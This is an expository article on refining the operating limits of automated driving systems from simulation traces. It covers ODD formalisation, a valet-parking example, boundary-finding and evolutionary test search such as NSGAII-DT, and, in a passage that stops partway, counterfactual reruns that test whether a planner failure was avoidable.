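# Refining the safe operating limits of automated driving systems from simulation traces

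## Operating limits, simulation traces and planner failures

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. Few developers design one for every road and all weather, so engineers state the conditions in which it should work, such as a top speed, a type of road or a minimum visibility. They then try to show that it drives safely within those conditions. Much of this testing happens in simulation, where they can repeat dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of the car, thousands of times without hurting anyone. Sometimes the simulated car hits the pedestrian even though every stated condition held. The fault may lie in the conditions, the driving software, the safety requirement or the simulation, and the engineers have to find out which before they change anything.

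### The planner and its operating conditions

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, reserves the name "automated driving system" for systems that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination and scheduling the trip.

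In most automated driving systems, perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner uses that list, a map and a destination to choose the vehicle's path and speed. A controller turns that choice into steering and braking commands, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later. The same collision can happen because the planner has a perfect list of objects but picks a speed from which the car cannot stop in time, or because the planner works as designed but a pedestrian is missing from the list.

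The system's operational design domain (ODD) is the full set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. SAE's definition covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE does not define "operating condition" or "restriction". Shakeri starts instead from the operational domain, which is every combination of values that the attributes of the surroundings can take. The ODD is then the subset of those combinations in which the system is designed to operate safely, and a finite list of statements defines it.

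Each statement, or operating limit, has three parts: an attribute, a comparison and a value. Shakeri's example is a system for motorways without pedestrians at speeds below 60 km/h:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The word "and" joins the three statements, so a situation lies inside the ODD only if all of them are true. A computer can check such a list directly. A runtime monitor, the software that checks during driving whether the vehicle is within its limits, has to evaluate these statements using the current sensor readings.

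The list does not settle whether conditions it omits are allowed. Under Shakeri's "permissive" assumption, a specification that does not mention road types allows all of them. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, take the "restrictive" reading, in which the ODD contains only what is explicitly included. If a car skids on a wet floor and the specification does not mention wet floors, the car failed inside its limits on the permissive reading, but on the restrictive reading it should not have been operating there.

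Some limits also involve several attributes at once. A safe speed may depend on visibility, so neither a speed limit nor a visibility limit alone describes what the system can handle. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, write that the ranges of single parameters are often evident, but that the relations between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand when complex processes such as weather are involved. This difficulty is a large part of the reason for learning limits from test results.

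The ODD also matters to regulators. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The draft text required manufacturers to describe the ODD, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### A car that parks itself

Automated valet parking is a convenient example because the task is small. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and the system drives it to a free bay and later brings it back. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe a version that the car-parts supplier DENSO developed in FOCETA, an EU-funded research project. They point out that a slow car can reach a safe state simply by stopping, and that a car park has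 clear boundaries that engineers can describe in detail. However, pedestrians move unpredictably, and pillars and parked vehicles hide them.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture of the same system. A path planner computes a collision-free route from the drop-off zone to the bay, and a path follower keeps the car on it. An emergency brake stops the car when the object detector, a trained neural network, recognises an obstacle within a safety distance. The main safety requirement reads, "The ego vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians, unless its velocity is zero." The ego vehicle is the car under test, and the exception covers cases where somebody walks into it while it is stationary.

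Papers differ on whether the emergency brake is part of the planner. Sorokin and colleagues group it with the path follower as "control". Esen and Liao divide planning into three stages. The first sets a geometric path, the second sets target values for speed and steering along it, and the third, a "dynamic planner", adjusts those targets to the detected objects. In their system, the emergency brake is the dynamic planner. If the planner is whatever chooses path and speed from sensor output, the brake belongs to it, and braking too late after a correct detection is a planner failure.

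Esen and Liao also list some of the limits. The car's speed must stay between −1 m/s (reversing) and 2.8 m/s (about 10 km/h, the limit for parking areas in many European countries). Driving lanes must be free of snow and ice, and at least 3 metres wide for one-way traffic or 5 metres otherwise. The car can control its own speed, but it can only respond to ice by detecting it and stopping. A separate component requirement is a deceleration of at least 7 m/s² when the detector reports a pedestrian who is too close in both distance and time. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives a longer set of limits for the parking system from a hazard analysis, including limits on fog, rain and lighting.

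### From a simulation run to a pass or a fail

A simulated test begins with a scenario, a template that leaves some quantities, called scenario parameters, open. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023) presents an open-source tool that automates such tests. Its pedestrian-crossing scenario has three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts to walk. In one demonstration, these range from 1 to 22 m/s, 0.5 to 3 m/s and 0 to 60 metres, respectively. Choosing one value for each parameter defines a single run.

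The simulator returns a trace, which records the position, orientation and speed of every actor at each time step of the run. Even short runs produce long traces. In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) tested a valet parking system with a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked car. Each run lasted ten seconds with a sampling rate of 100, which gives about a thousand rows at 100 samples a second. To label the run, engineers reduce those rows to one or two numbers. OpenSBT's example uses the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian and the car's speed at that moment. A run counts as a failure if the distance is zero and the speed is above zero.

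In an invented trace, a car drives at 2.5 m/s, within its limit of 2.8 m/s. A pedestrian waits two seconds, then walks out from behind a parked van at 1.5 m/s and enters the lane at 3.0 seconds, 0.80 metres in front of the car's bumper. The detector takes 0.2 seconds to report the pedestrian, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Time (s) | Car speed (m/s) | Distance to pedestrian (m) | Decision |
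|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 | continue |
| 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.55 | continue |
| 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.30 | full brake |
| 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 | full brake |
| 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.00 | full brake |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.00 | full brake |
| 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 | stopped |

The minimum distance while the car is moving is zero, so the run fails. The condition that the car is moving matters because the distance is zero in three rows, and in the last of them the car is stationary. A program that took the speed from that row would wrongly record a pass. Contact happened between 3.3 and 3.4 seconds, at about 1.4 m/s, but the rows are too far apart in time to show that speed.

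The same outcome follows from a formula. A car at speed v, with a detection delay τ and a braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. With v = 2.5, τ = 0.2 and a = 7 this comes to 0.95 metres, and the car had 0.80. Setting the formula equal to 0.80 and solving for v gives 2.23 m/s. That is the boundary, the place where outcomes change from safe to unsafe, for a pedestrian who steps out at this distance. Real systems have no such tidy formula, because the detector's delay varies with light, angle and clothing, and engineers have to find the boundary by running the simulator.

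The choice of measure can change whether a test passes or fails. Nejati and colleagues measured distance to the front of the car to steer the search towards realistic frontal collisions. They counted a failure only when the car hit the pedestrian at high speed, using a threshold suited to their system. The parking requirement has no speed threshold, so a contact at 1.4 m/s violates it but might well pass under a rule about high speeds.

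### Inside or outside, pass or fail

Each run now carries two labels. It took place inside the operating limits or outside them, and it passed or failed. With the 2.8 m/s limit and the same invented car, four runs fill the four combinations:

| Car speed | Pedestrian steps out at | Limits | Outcome | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 0.80 m | inside | pass | correct acceptance |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.80 m | inside | fail | false acceptance |
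| 3.0 m/s | 2.00 m | outside | pass | needless exclusion |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.80 m | outside | fail | correct exclusion |

A false acceptance is a condition that the limits allow but in which the system fails. The failing run is an example, because the car failed while respecting every operating limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe this case when they write that traces may reveal failures "even if earlier boundaries were satisfied". A needless exclusion is a condition that the limits forbid although the system handles it safely. False acceptances can injure people, but preventing them all through stricter limits can make the car useless, as a speed limit of zero would. Each needless exclusion makes the system less useful.

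The two runs at 3.0 m/s show why a single number cannot sort all cases correctly. Whether that speed is safe depends on where the pedestrian appears, which is unknown in advance. An operating limit must use attributes that can be checked beforehand, such as speed, lane width or whether vehicles are parked beside the lane. These attributes only partly overlap with the scenario parameters that determine a run's outcome. One passing run is therefore not enough to show that a condition is safe, because it tests only one pedestrian scenario.

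Both errors appear when limits come from data. Christensen and colleagues warn that a learned ODD includes any unsafe conditions present in the records and excludes valid conditions absent from them. They tested their method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they could compare the learned region with a known ODD. They set the method to wrongly exclude at most 10 per cent of conditions like those recorded. For the vertical half of the system, more than 99 per cent of the test points inside the learned region belonged to the known ODD, but the region included only 59 per cent of the test points that belonged to the known ODD. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain, so the 10 per cent limit gave no protection there. The comparison concerns membership of a reference ODD, not collisions, but the mechanism would be the same in a car park, where a learned region with almost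 no false acceptances could still exclude many conditions in which the system works.

Testers tend to see false acceptances but not needless exclusions. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter that confines the search for test scenarios to relevant ones. A search confined this way never runs the car outside the limits, so it can discover only false acceptances.

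### Four remedies for one gap

The failure at 2.5 m/s has four possible remedies, and the trace alone does not decide between them.

The engineers can narrow the limit by lowering the top speed to 2.2 m/s. This would prevent this collision and every other in which the pedestrian steps out at least 0.80 metres ahead, but it would also slow the car in empty aisles where 2.8 m/s was harmless. A joint limit that applies the lower speed only beside parked vehicles would slow the car less often.

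They can repair the planner or the components that feed it. If the detector reported the pedestrian after 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2, the car would stop about 10 centimetres short. The boundary would move from 2.23 to 2.72 m/s, so a small range of speeds just under the limit would still be falsely accepted. Better information can bring larger gains. *Infrastructure-Assisted Collaborative Perception in Automated Valet Parking* (2024) simulated valet parking with people crossing from between parked vehicles. A roadside camera and lidar (a laser scanner) together raised the maximum safe cruising speed by 3 m/s, which is more than the 2.8 m/s top speed that DENSO's system allows.

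They can correct the requirement, which is sometimes wrong. Allowing for a pedestrian who steps out 0.30 metres ahead would limit the invented car to about 1.1 m/s, slower than walking pace. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) reports the same conflict on a simulated city road, where a car that tried to avoid many such collisions moved very slowly and uncomfortably. The paper suggests either changing the street so that nobody can step out of hiding right beside the traffic, or publicly accepting that some of these accidents are unavoidable. But correcting the requirement is the remedy that deserves the most suspicion, because it removes a failure from the records without changing what the car does.

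The simulator may also be at fault and need correcting. The 0.2-second delay might come from the software link between simulator and detector and be absent from the real vehicle. One check is to run the same test in another simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg et al., 2020) repeated a set of pedestrian tests in two industry-grade simulators. A collision that occurs in only one of two simulators is weak evidence against the planner, though agreement between them does not prove that either matches real driving.

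Engineers need evidence beyond positions and speeds to choose among the remedies. Nejati and colleagues report that an earlier study of an emergency brake recorded the detector's certainty and searched for collisions in which that certainty was high. The system had detected the pedestrian in those runs, so the collisions were attributed to the braking. Their own valet parking system did not output the detector's certainty, so they could not separate detection failures from braking failures in this way.

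### The refinement loop

Refinement means revising an existing operating limit so that it agrees better with observed outcomes. Esen and Liao describe a version in which simulation traces lead to updates to the requirements and the ODD, and the engineering cycle then starts again. The general loop has five steps.

1. Search. Engineers choose scenario parameters and run the simulator, looking for failures. They cannot try everything. One valet parking run took Nejati and colleagues about 19 seconds to compute, so a grid of 100 values for each of three parameters would occupy a single computer for some 220 days.

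2. Label. A program applies the safety requirement to each trace and checks whether the car respected every operating limit. The second check has to cover the whole trace up to the failure, because a car may start inside its limits and leave them on the way.

3. Attribute. For each gap, the engineers decide whether the limit, the planner, the requirement or the simulator is at fault. Only the gaps that they trace to the limit should shape a new one.

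4. Revise. They change the limit and keep a record of the change. Skoglund and colleagues ask for version control that documents the reason and the approval for every modification, and for an analysis of its effect on safety.

5. Retest. The revised limit will naturally suit the runs that produced it, so its test needs held-out runs, which played no part in the revision. The new limit also sets the bounds for the next search. In the scheme of Sorokin and colleagues, constraints derived from traces go back to the testing tool as an updated ODD. If the engineers repaired the planner instead, the old traces describe a system that no longer exists, and the runs that used to pass need repeating along with those that failed.

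## Searching simulations for failures and describing where they cluster, 2016 to 2019

The refinement loop starts with a search, since engineers need failures to learn from before they can revise a limit. In the late 2010s, researchers searched with two aims. Some looked for the boundary between safe and failing runs, so their simulations clustered on both sides of it. Others looked for as many failures as possible and then described the conditions they shared. The field was busy enough that a 2021 review by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, covered 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on methods for finding scenarios with a potential risk of harm.

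### The cost of sampling blindly

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and stops the car. Their test scenario has nine parameters. Four describe the road and the weather and take values from a list, which gives 11,242 combinations. One simulation takes 1.2 minutes on average, so running each combination once would take a single simulator more than nine days. The other five, which set the motion of the car and the pedestrian, are continuous. Testing only ten values of each with every combination would take 1.1 billion runs, or about 2,600 years.

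Random sampling needs no grid, but it wastes runs when failures are rare. A single simulator completes 1,200 of these runs in 24 hours. If one condition in a thousand leads to a failure, a day of random sampling finds about one on average and has a 30 per cent chance of finding none. One failure is too few to place a limit. Latin hypercube sampling, a common improvement, divides each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are runs and uses every interval once. This prevents clumps and large holes, but engineers still choose all the runs before seeing any results.

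If engineers sample conditions at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road, the share of failing runs estimates how often the car would fail there. A directed search doesn't provide this estimate because it is designed to favor dangerous conditions.

In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each result a smaller weight so that they can still estimate how often failures would occur. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) cites speed-ups of up to 100,000 times for a car-following scenario and 20,000 times for a lane change. However, engineers must know roughly which conditions are dangerous before they start. They often learn this from accident databases or recordings of ordinary driving, but Batsch and colleagues point out that these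 sources may lack the failures that automation itself introduces. Alternatively, engineers can use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

### Looking for the boundary itself

*Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Gupta, 2017) took this approach for autonomous vehicles in general. It was followed by a journal paper, *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018), and the dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes the method in detail. The dissertation's main test case is an uncrewed underwater vehicle, but the method treats the vehicle's software as a black box, so it would work the same way for a car's planner.

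Mullins sorts runs into "performance modes", such as completing the mission safely or returning home without completing it. A boundary is where a small change in the scenario moves the vehicle from one mode to another. If the only modes are pass and fail, an operating limit should follow this boundary. The output includes boundary pairs, which are pairs of very similar runs with different outcomes. In one pair, the vehicle took the same path in both runs until it reached a barrier, which it got round in only one of them. An engineer can look for the cause in the few parameters that differ between the two runs.

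Mullins gives two reasons against using an optimiser to search for the worst failures. An optimiser returns highly refined solutions from a single region without exploring the rest, and it needs a numerical definition of "worst", which is hard to design and usually suits only one system.

The boundary search works in batches. After a first random batch, the program fits a statistical model to all the results so far. It then generates many random candidate scenarios, gives each a score, simulates the highest-scoring ones and refits the model. In one version the score of a candidate x is

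|∇μ(x)|^g × σ(x)^v

where μ is the predicted outcome, ∇μ is how steeply that prediction changes around x, and σ is its uncertainty. The engineers choose the exponents g and v to set the balance between the two factors. A candidate scores highly if the outcome seems to change sharply there and no earlier run lies close by.

That version becomes slow with many runs, because doubling the number of runs makes the model take eight times as long to fit. A faster version looks only at the earlier runs nearest the candidate and scores the candidate by multiplying their disagreement by their average distance from it. For pass and fail labels, disagreement is the share of pairs with different labels. Four neighbours form six pairs, so if two passed and two failed, four of the six pairs differ and the disagreement is 0.67. If all four passed, the disagreement is zero, and so is the candidate's score,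 however far away the neighbours are. The search can therefore miss a small pocket of failures if no early run lands in it.

Mullins tested the faster version on an artificial function with three inputs and known boundaries. It needed about 12,100 samples to converge, against 26,200 for an evenly spread design. The gain was smaller for the underwater vehicle, whose scenario had 18 parameters, a space that even a million runs cover sparsely. Mullins submitted a million runs with each method, of which about 850,000 were valid for the even design and 883,000 for the search. The search reduced the average distance to the boundary by only around 10 per cent, but it placed at least 50 per cent more samples on the less common boundaries.

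Parameters that have no effect on the outcome make the search harder because they make similar runs look far apart. When Mullins added up to ten such parameters to the artificial function, the share of samples near the boundary fell by about 90 per cent. With a version that estimated the importance of each parameter and shrank the unimportant ones, the share fell by only about 15 per cent.

The search also relies on a scenario giving the same outcome each time it is run. Mullins added random currents and navigation errors to the underwater simulation and ran each scenario ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle was as likely to hit an obstacle on its way home as to return safely. With this randomness, the boundary becomes a band in which both outcomes are possible. On the artificial function, the search's performance dropped steeply as the share of random wrong outcomes rose from zero to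 10 per cent, because each wrong outcome looked like a new boundary. The search still did better than the even design.

### Gaussian processes on the road

Batsch and colleagues brought the idea of a performance boundary to road vehicles in 2019. In their scenario, a car with a radar sensor comes round a bend with a radius of 50 metres and meets the back of a slow traffic jam. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the jam's speed from 5 to 20 km/h, and the radar's opening angle from 10 to 25 degrees.

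They estimated the boundary with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the outcome of an untried condition from nearby runs and becomes less certain further away from them. Because the outcomes are labels (collision or no collision), the model first predicts a hidden score that can take any value, and an S-shaped function converts that score into a probability between 0 and 1. The estimated boundary lies where the two outcomes are equally likely.

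Batsch and colleagues drew sets of 100 and 1,000 runs in advance, either at random or by Latin hypercube sampling, whereas Mullins used a model to choose the next run. They left adaptive sampling for future work. They kept a tenth of each set for testing. With 100 runs, the model misclassified none of the ten random test runs and one of the ten Latin hypercube test runs, but ten test runs per method are too few to rank the methods. The distance between the two estimated boundaries is a better sign of the uncertainty. The largest distance was 4.5 with 100 runs, in a space whose axes are km/h and degrees, and it fell to 1.25 with 1,000 runs.

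One point on the estimated boundary had a car speed of 47.25 km/h, a jam speed of 15.5 km/h and a radar angle of 12.25 degrees. The closest runs on either side were a collision at 47.27 km/h with an angle of 11.36 degrees and a safe stop at 46.97 km/h with an angle of 13.33 degrees. The point itself is a prediction that nobody had simulated, so engineers who want to set a limit there should simulate it first.

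Two years later, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2021) presented the adaptive version in *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes*. They simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, in a scenario with five parameters. They scored each run by its smallest time-to-collision, which is the distance between car and pedestrian divided by their closing speed. They targeted a score of 1.5 seconds, so their boundary separates critical encounters from harmless ones, and most runs close to it are near misses rather than collisions.

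They started with 100 evenly spread runs. In each round the program generated 1,000 random candidates, discarded those in which car and pedestrian would never come into conflict, and scored the rest with

1.96σ − |ŷ − 1.5|

where ŷ is the predicted time-to-collision and σ is treated as the prediction's standard deviation. Suppose that one candidate has a prediction of 1.6 seconds and an uncertainty of 0.1. Its score is 0.196 − 0.1, or about 0.10. Another has a prediction of 2.5 seconds, much further from the target, but an uncertainty of 0.8. Its score is 1.568 − 1.0, or about 0.57, so the program simulates the second one. Near the target the formula favours conditions that the model knows little about, and it occasionally sends a run far away to explore.

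Over three repetitions, 71 to 75 per cent of the 100 new runs came within 0.5 seconds of the target. The run furthest from the target had a time-to-collision of 11 seconds. Batsch and colleagues do not report this percentage for the evenly spread runs, so it is unclear how much the search improved on them.

Ryu and Wei (2022), in *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method*, made such a comparison for a path planner. They estimated the boundary with a support vector machine, an alternative to decision trees that fits a dividing surface between two classes, and measured uncertainty with a Gaussian process. They chose each new run to be close to the current boundary and highly uncertain. This boundary classified conditions considerably more accurately than one learned from random or Latin hypercube samples. These methods all scatter points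 around the boundary, whereas a method from 2026 traces it as a contour line.

### Evolving scenarios towards failure

Evolutionary search is used for the other aim, collecting failures. It simulates a population of scenarios and keeps the most dangerous. It then creates new scenarios from these through crossover, which mixes the parameter values of two parents, and mutation, which changes a value at random. The program simulates the new generation and selects again. After several generations, most scenarios in the population are usually dangerous.

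Ben Abdessalem and colleagues cite work from 2004 in which Bühler and Wegener used the technique to test an automated parking system. In 2016 Ben Abdessalem, Nejati, Briand and Stifter applied it to a pedestrian-detection system, using neural networks to filter out unpromising scenarios before simulation. They varied only the moving objects, not the road or the weather, and found a set of individual failures.

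"Most dangerous" needs a definition when several measures matter. For the emergency brake, the group used three: the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the car's field of view, the car's speed at the collision, and the certainty of the pedestrian detection. Their search algorithm, NSGA-II, compares runs on each measure separately instead of adding the measures up. It ranks one run above another only if the run is at least as close to the failure the testers want to find on every measure, and closer on at least one. Suppose three runs have equal distances. A collision at 40 km/h with a certainty of 0.6 beats one at 35 km/h with a certainty of 0.5. Neither beats a third at 32 km/h with a certainty of 0.9, and the third beats neither of them, so the algorithm keeps the first and third. The runs that no other run beats form the Pareto front.

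However, an evolutionary search can get stuck in a less dangerous part of the space when there are many parameters. It also produces a list of failures without describing what they have in common. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used decision trees to address both problems.

### How a decision tree picks a threshold

A decision tree divides runs into groups by applying one condition after another, each on a single parameter. To illustrate how the first condition arises, suppose engineers run ten simulations of the invented parking car, which needs 0.95 metres to stop from 2.5 m/s. In nine runs, a pedestrian steps out 0.80 metres ahead. The car passes at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 m/s and fails at 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.8 m/s. In the tenth run, it passes at 2.4 m/s because the pedestrian steps out 1.00 metre ahead.

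The usual measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. Six of the ten runs passed and four failed, so the impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A group with only one label has an impurity of zero. The program tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring speeds, works out the impurity on both sides, and averages the two in proportion to the number of runs. These are four of the nine thresholds it would try:

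| Speed threshold | Runs below | Runs above | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 m/s | 4 passes | 2 passes, 4 failures | 0.27 |
| 2.10 m/s | 5 passes | 1 pass, 4 failures | 0.16 |
| 2.35 m/s | 5 passes, 1 failure | 1 pass, 3 failures | 0.32 |
| 2.45 m/s | 6 passes, 1 failure | 3 failures | 0.17 |

The threshold at 2.10 m/s gives the lowest average impurity, 0.16. The five runs below it have an impurity of zero, and the five above it have an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32.

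The 2.10 m/s threshold is the midpoint between 1.9 and 2.3 m/s. The engineers ran no simulations between those speeds, so any threshold in that range would sort the ten runs equally well. The stopping formula puts the real boundary for this pedestrian at 2.23 m/s, which makes a limit of 2.10 slightly too strict. If the real boundary were 2.00 m/s, the same ten runs would produce the same threshold, but a limit of 2.10 would allow speeds at which the car hits the pedestrian. A few extra runs between 1.9 and 2.3 m/s would show whether the boundary is above or below 2.10.

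The tree can now split the faster group again, this time by the pedestrian's distance. A threshold of 0.90 metres, halfway between 0.80 and 1.00, separates the remaining pass from the four failures. The failing leaf (the end of a branch) now covers runs with "speed above 2.10 m/s and distance below 0.90 metres". This sorts all ten runs correctly but misclassifies some other cases. At 2.8 m/s, for example, the car needs 1.12 metres to stop, so it hits a pedestrian who steps out 1.00 metre ahead, but the tree classifies this case as a pass. Such errors occur because the real boundary is a curve in speed and distance, and a tree can only draw straight edges parallel to the axes.

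Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose decision trees because the regions they define have straight edges. Engineers can read each leaf as a short list of conditions, which they cannot do with the surface that a support vector machine fits.

### Searching inside the failing leaves

The combined algorithm, NSGAII-DT, alternates between evolving scenarios and fitting trees:

1. The program simulates 100 varied scenarios, which takes about two hours for the emergency brake.
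2. NSGA-II evolves them for five generations across the whole space.
3. The program labels every run so far as critical or non-critical. This costs no extra simulation, because the search has already computed the measures that the label needs.
4. It fits a decision tree to all the labelled runs.
5. It treats each leaf with more than 50 per cent critical runs as a critical region. NSGA-II starts from the runs already inside the region and evolves them for another five generations without leaving it. The program skips leaves that are already at least 95 per cent critical, since there is little left to learn about them.
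6. It fits a new tree to all the old and new runs and returns to step 5 until the time is up.

An early tree for the emergency brake covered 1,200 runs, of which 21 per cent were critical. The first split was on the shape of the road. On straight roads, ramps and the tightest bends, 2 per cent of runs were critical, compared with 41 per cent on bends with a radius of 10 to 40 metres. Two more splits, on the direction and speed of the pedestrian, led to a leaf that covered a quarter of the input space and contained 230 runs, 69 per cent of them critical. A later tree had three critical leaves, each covering 2 or 3 per cent of the space, in which 83, 71 and 63 per cent of runs were critical.

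The search was designed to find failures, so these percentages are not failure rates, and a uniform sample from the same leaf could give a lower share. In the later tree, roughly a quarter of all critical runs lay outside the three critical leaves, in branches where most runs were non-critical. Engineers who excluded only the critical leaves from the ODD would still allow the conditions that produced those failures.

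### The emergency-braking study

The study tested an automatic brake from the group's industrial partner, IEE, in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. The brake assists a human driver, but testing it poses the same problem as testing a planner. Precipitation, fog, road shape and visibility took values from lists. The five continuous parameters were the car's speed (1 to 90 km/h) and the pedestrian's speed (1 to 18 km/h), direction and two starting coordinates.

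A run was critical if the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the car's field of view, the detector identified a pedestrian with more than 50 per cent confidence, and the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. This definition excludes collisions in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the tree-guided search NSGAII-DT and plain NSGA-II for 24 hours each and repeated the comparison 15 times. Over all repetitions, NSGA-II produced 708 distinct scenarios, of which 411 were critical. NSGAII-DT produced 1,045, of which 731 were critical, 78 per cent more than NSGA-II found. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in one listed parameter or by a significant margin in one continuous parameter. NSGAII-DT's Pareto fronts also scored significantly better on two of three standard quality indicators, and its lead on the third was not statistically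 significant.

The critical regions became smaller and fitted the data better as the search went on. On average, they covered 17.2 per cent of the input space in the first trees and 3.5 per cent in the last. The first trees classified 57 per cent of runs correctly and the last 77 per cent. For critical runs, the figure rose from 50 to 89 per cent.

However, the researchers measured this fit on the same runs they had used to build the trees, so the 89 per cent does not measure how well the regions would predict held-out runs. They argue that they needed no separate test because they used the trees to guide the search and describe regions, not to predict outcomes. To limit overfitting, they did not split groups with fewer than a tenth of the runs, and they required each split to reduce the error by at least 1 per cent. Their approach is reasonable for that purpose, but an operating limit is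 a prediction about conditions that nobody has tested.

To find out whether the regions were useful, the researchers showed three of them to three senior engineers at IEE in two two-hour meetings. Only one of the engineers had worked with them on the study. The researchers took the regions from the best-fitting tree and drew them as road diagrams, without showing the tree. In one region, a car drives faster than about 36 km/h round a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 metres while a pedestrian crosses at less than 6.1 km/h. In another, the pedestrian moves faster, starts from a slightly smaller area and heads in a much narrower range of directions.

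The engineers understood the regions and found them plausible, because pedestrians enter the camera's view late on a bend. They suggested that a wider camera or a second one might detect pedestrians earlier on bends, and that the car could warn the driver to slow down, for example to below 30 km/h, on curved roads in residential areas. They also suggested using the regions for debugging, since a region that contradicts what engineers expect may point to an error in the system or the simulator. This had already happened during the study, when early results did not show bends as critical at all. The researchers traced this to a faulty time-to-collision output, which had caused them to label some real collisions as non-critical.

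Three engineers are a small sample, and a region that matches their intuition may still be inaccurate. But the suggested warning shows how a region might become an operating limit. It keeps the conditions on road shape and the car's speed, which the car can check in advance, and drops those on the pedestrian's speed and direction.

### The replication on valet parking

Nejati and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 on their valet parking system. Nejati had co-written the original study, but two researchers who had not taken part in it carried out the experiments. They varied only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how long the pedestrian waits before walking. They ran each algorithm for at least 300 minutes and repeated this ten times.

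The replication confirmed the main result. NSGAII-DT found 1,733 distinct critical scenarios and plain NSGA-II found 639, a ratio of 2.7, compared with 1.8 in the original study. But NSGAII-DT lost most of its advantage on the quality indicators. The two algorithms tied on one indicator and nearly tied on another, and plain NSGA-II did slightly better on the third. Nejati and colleagues suspect that differences in the systems, inputs and measures contributed to this change. They also found that two of the indicators can mislead when the sets of scenarios differ in size, as they do here because NSGAII-DT varies its population size. The replication did not measure how well the trees described the failing regions, so that part of the original study still had no independent check.

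The replication also cast doubt on the failure counts. Moving a pedestrian slightly to one side can produce a second "distinct" scenario that is essentially the same failure, so 1,733 scenarios may represent far fewer separate problems. Some of the original failures were invalid because the 2018 study's distance measure allowed cases in which the pedestrian walked into the side of the car. The replication therefore measured distance to the front of the car. Nejati and colleagues add that a failure is also invalid if it occurs outside the conditions the system is designed for.

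## Deciding which simulated failures count against the planner, from 2020

A search such as NSGAII-DT can return hundreds of failures, but many don't justify changing an operating limit. Sometimes another car swerves into the vehicle too late for any planner to react. Sometimes the planner would have stopped for a pedestrian, but the detector misses them, or the crash happens only because the simulator models the sensors badly. From 2020, researchers developed ways to check whether the car could have avoided a failure, which component caused it, and whether it also happens outside the simulator.

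### Rerunning the last two seconds

The most direct way to check whether a crash was avoidable is to put a different driver into the same emergency. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro et al., 2020) automated this check. In its simulations, the car being tested drives behind another car straight through an intersection without traffic lights. A third car either turns across the tested car's path or approaches from the side. The planner is a variant of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle in front. It brakes for the nearest vehicle within a fan-shaped area extending up to 20 metres ahead.

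After a crash, the program rewinds the simulation by 2.0 seconds and reruns it with a changed planner. The 2.0-second figure is based on research into human reaction times. If the program went back much further, the changed planner might drive into a completely different situation. In the rerun, the other cars respond to the changed planner instead of repeating their recorded movements.

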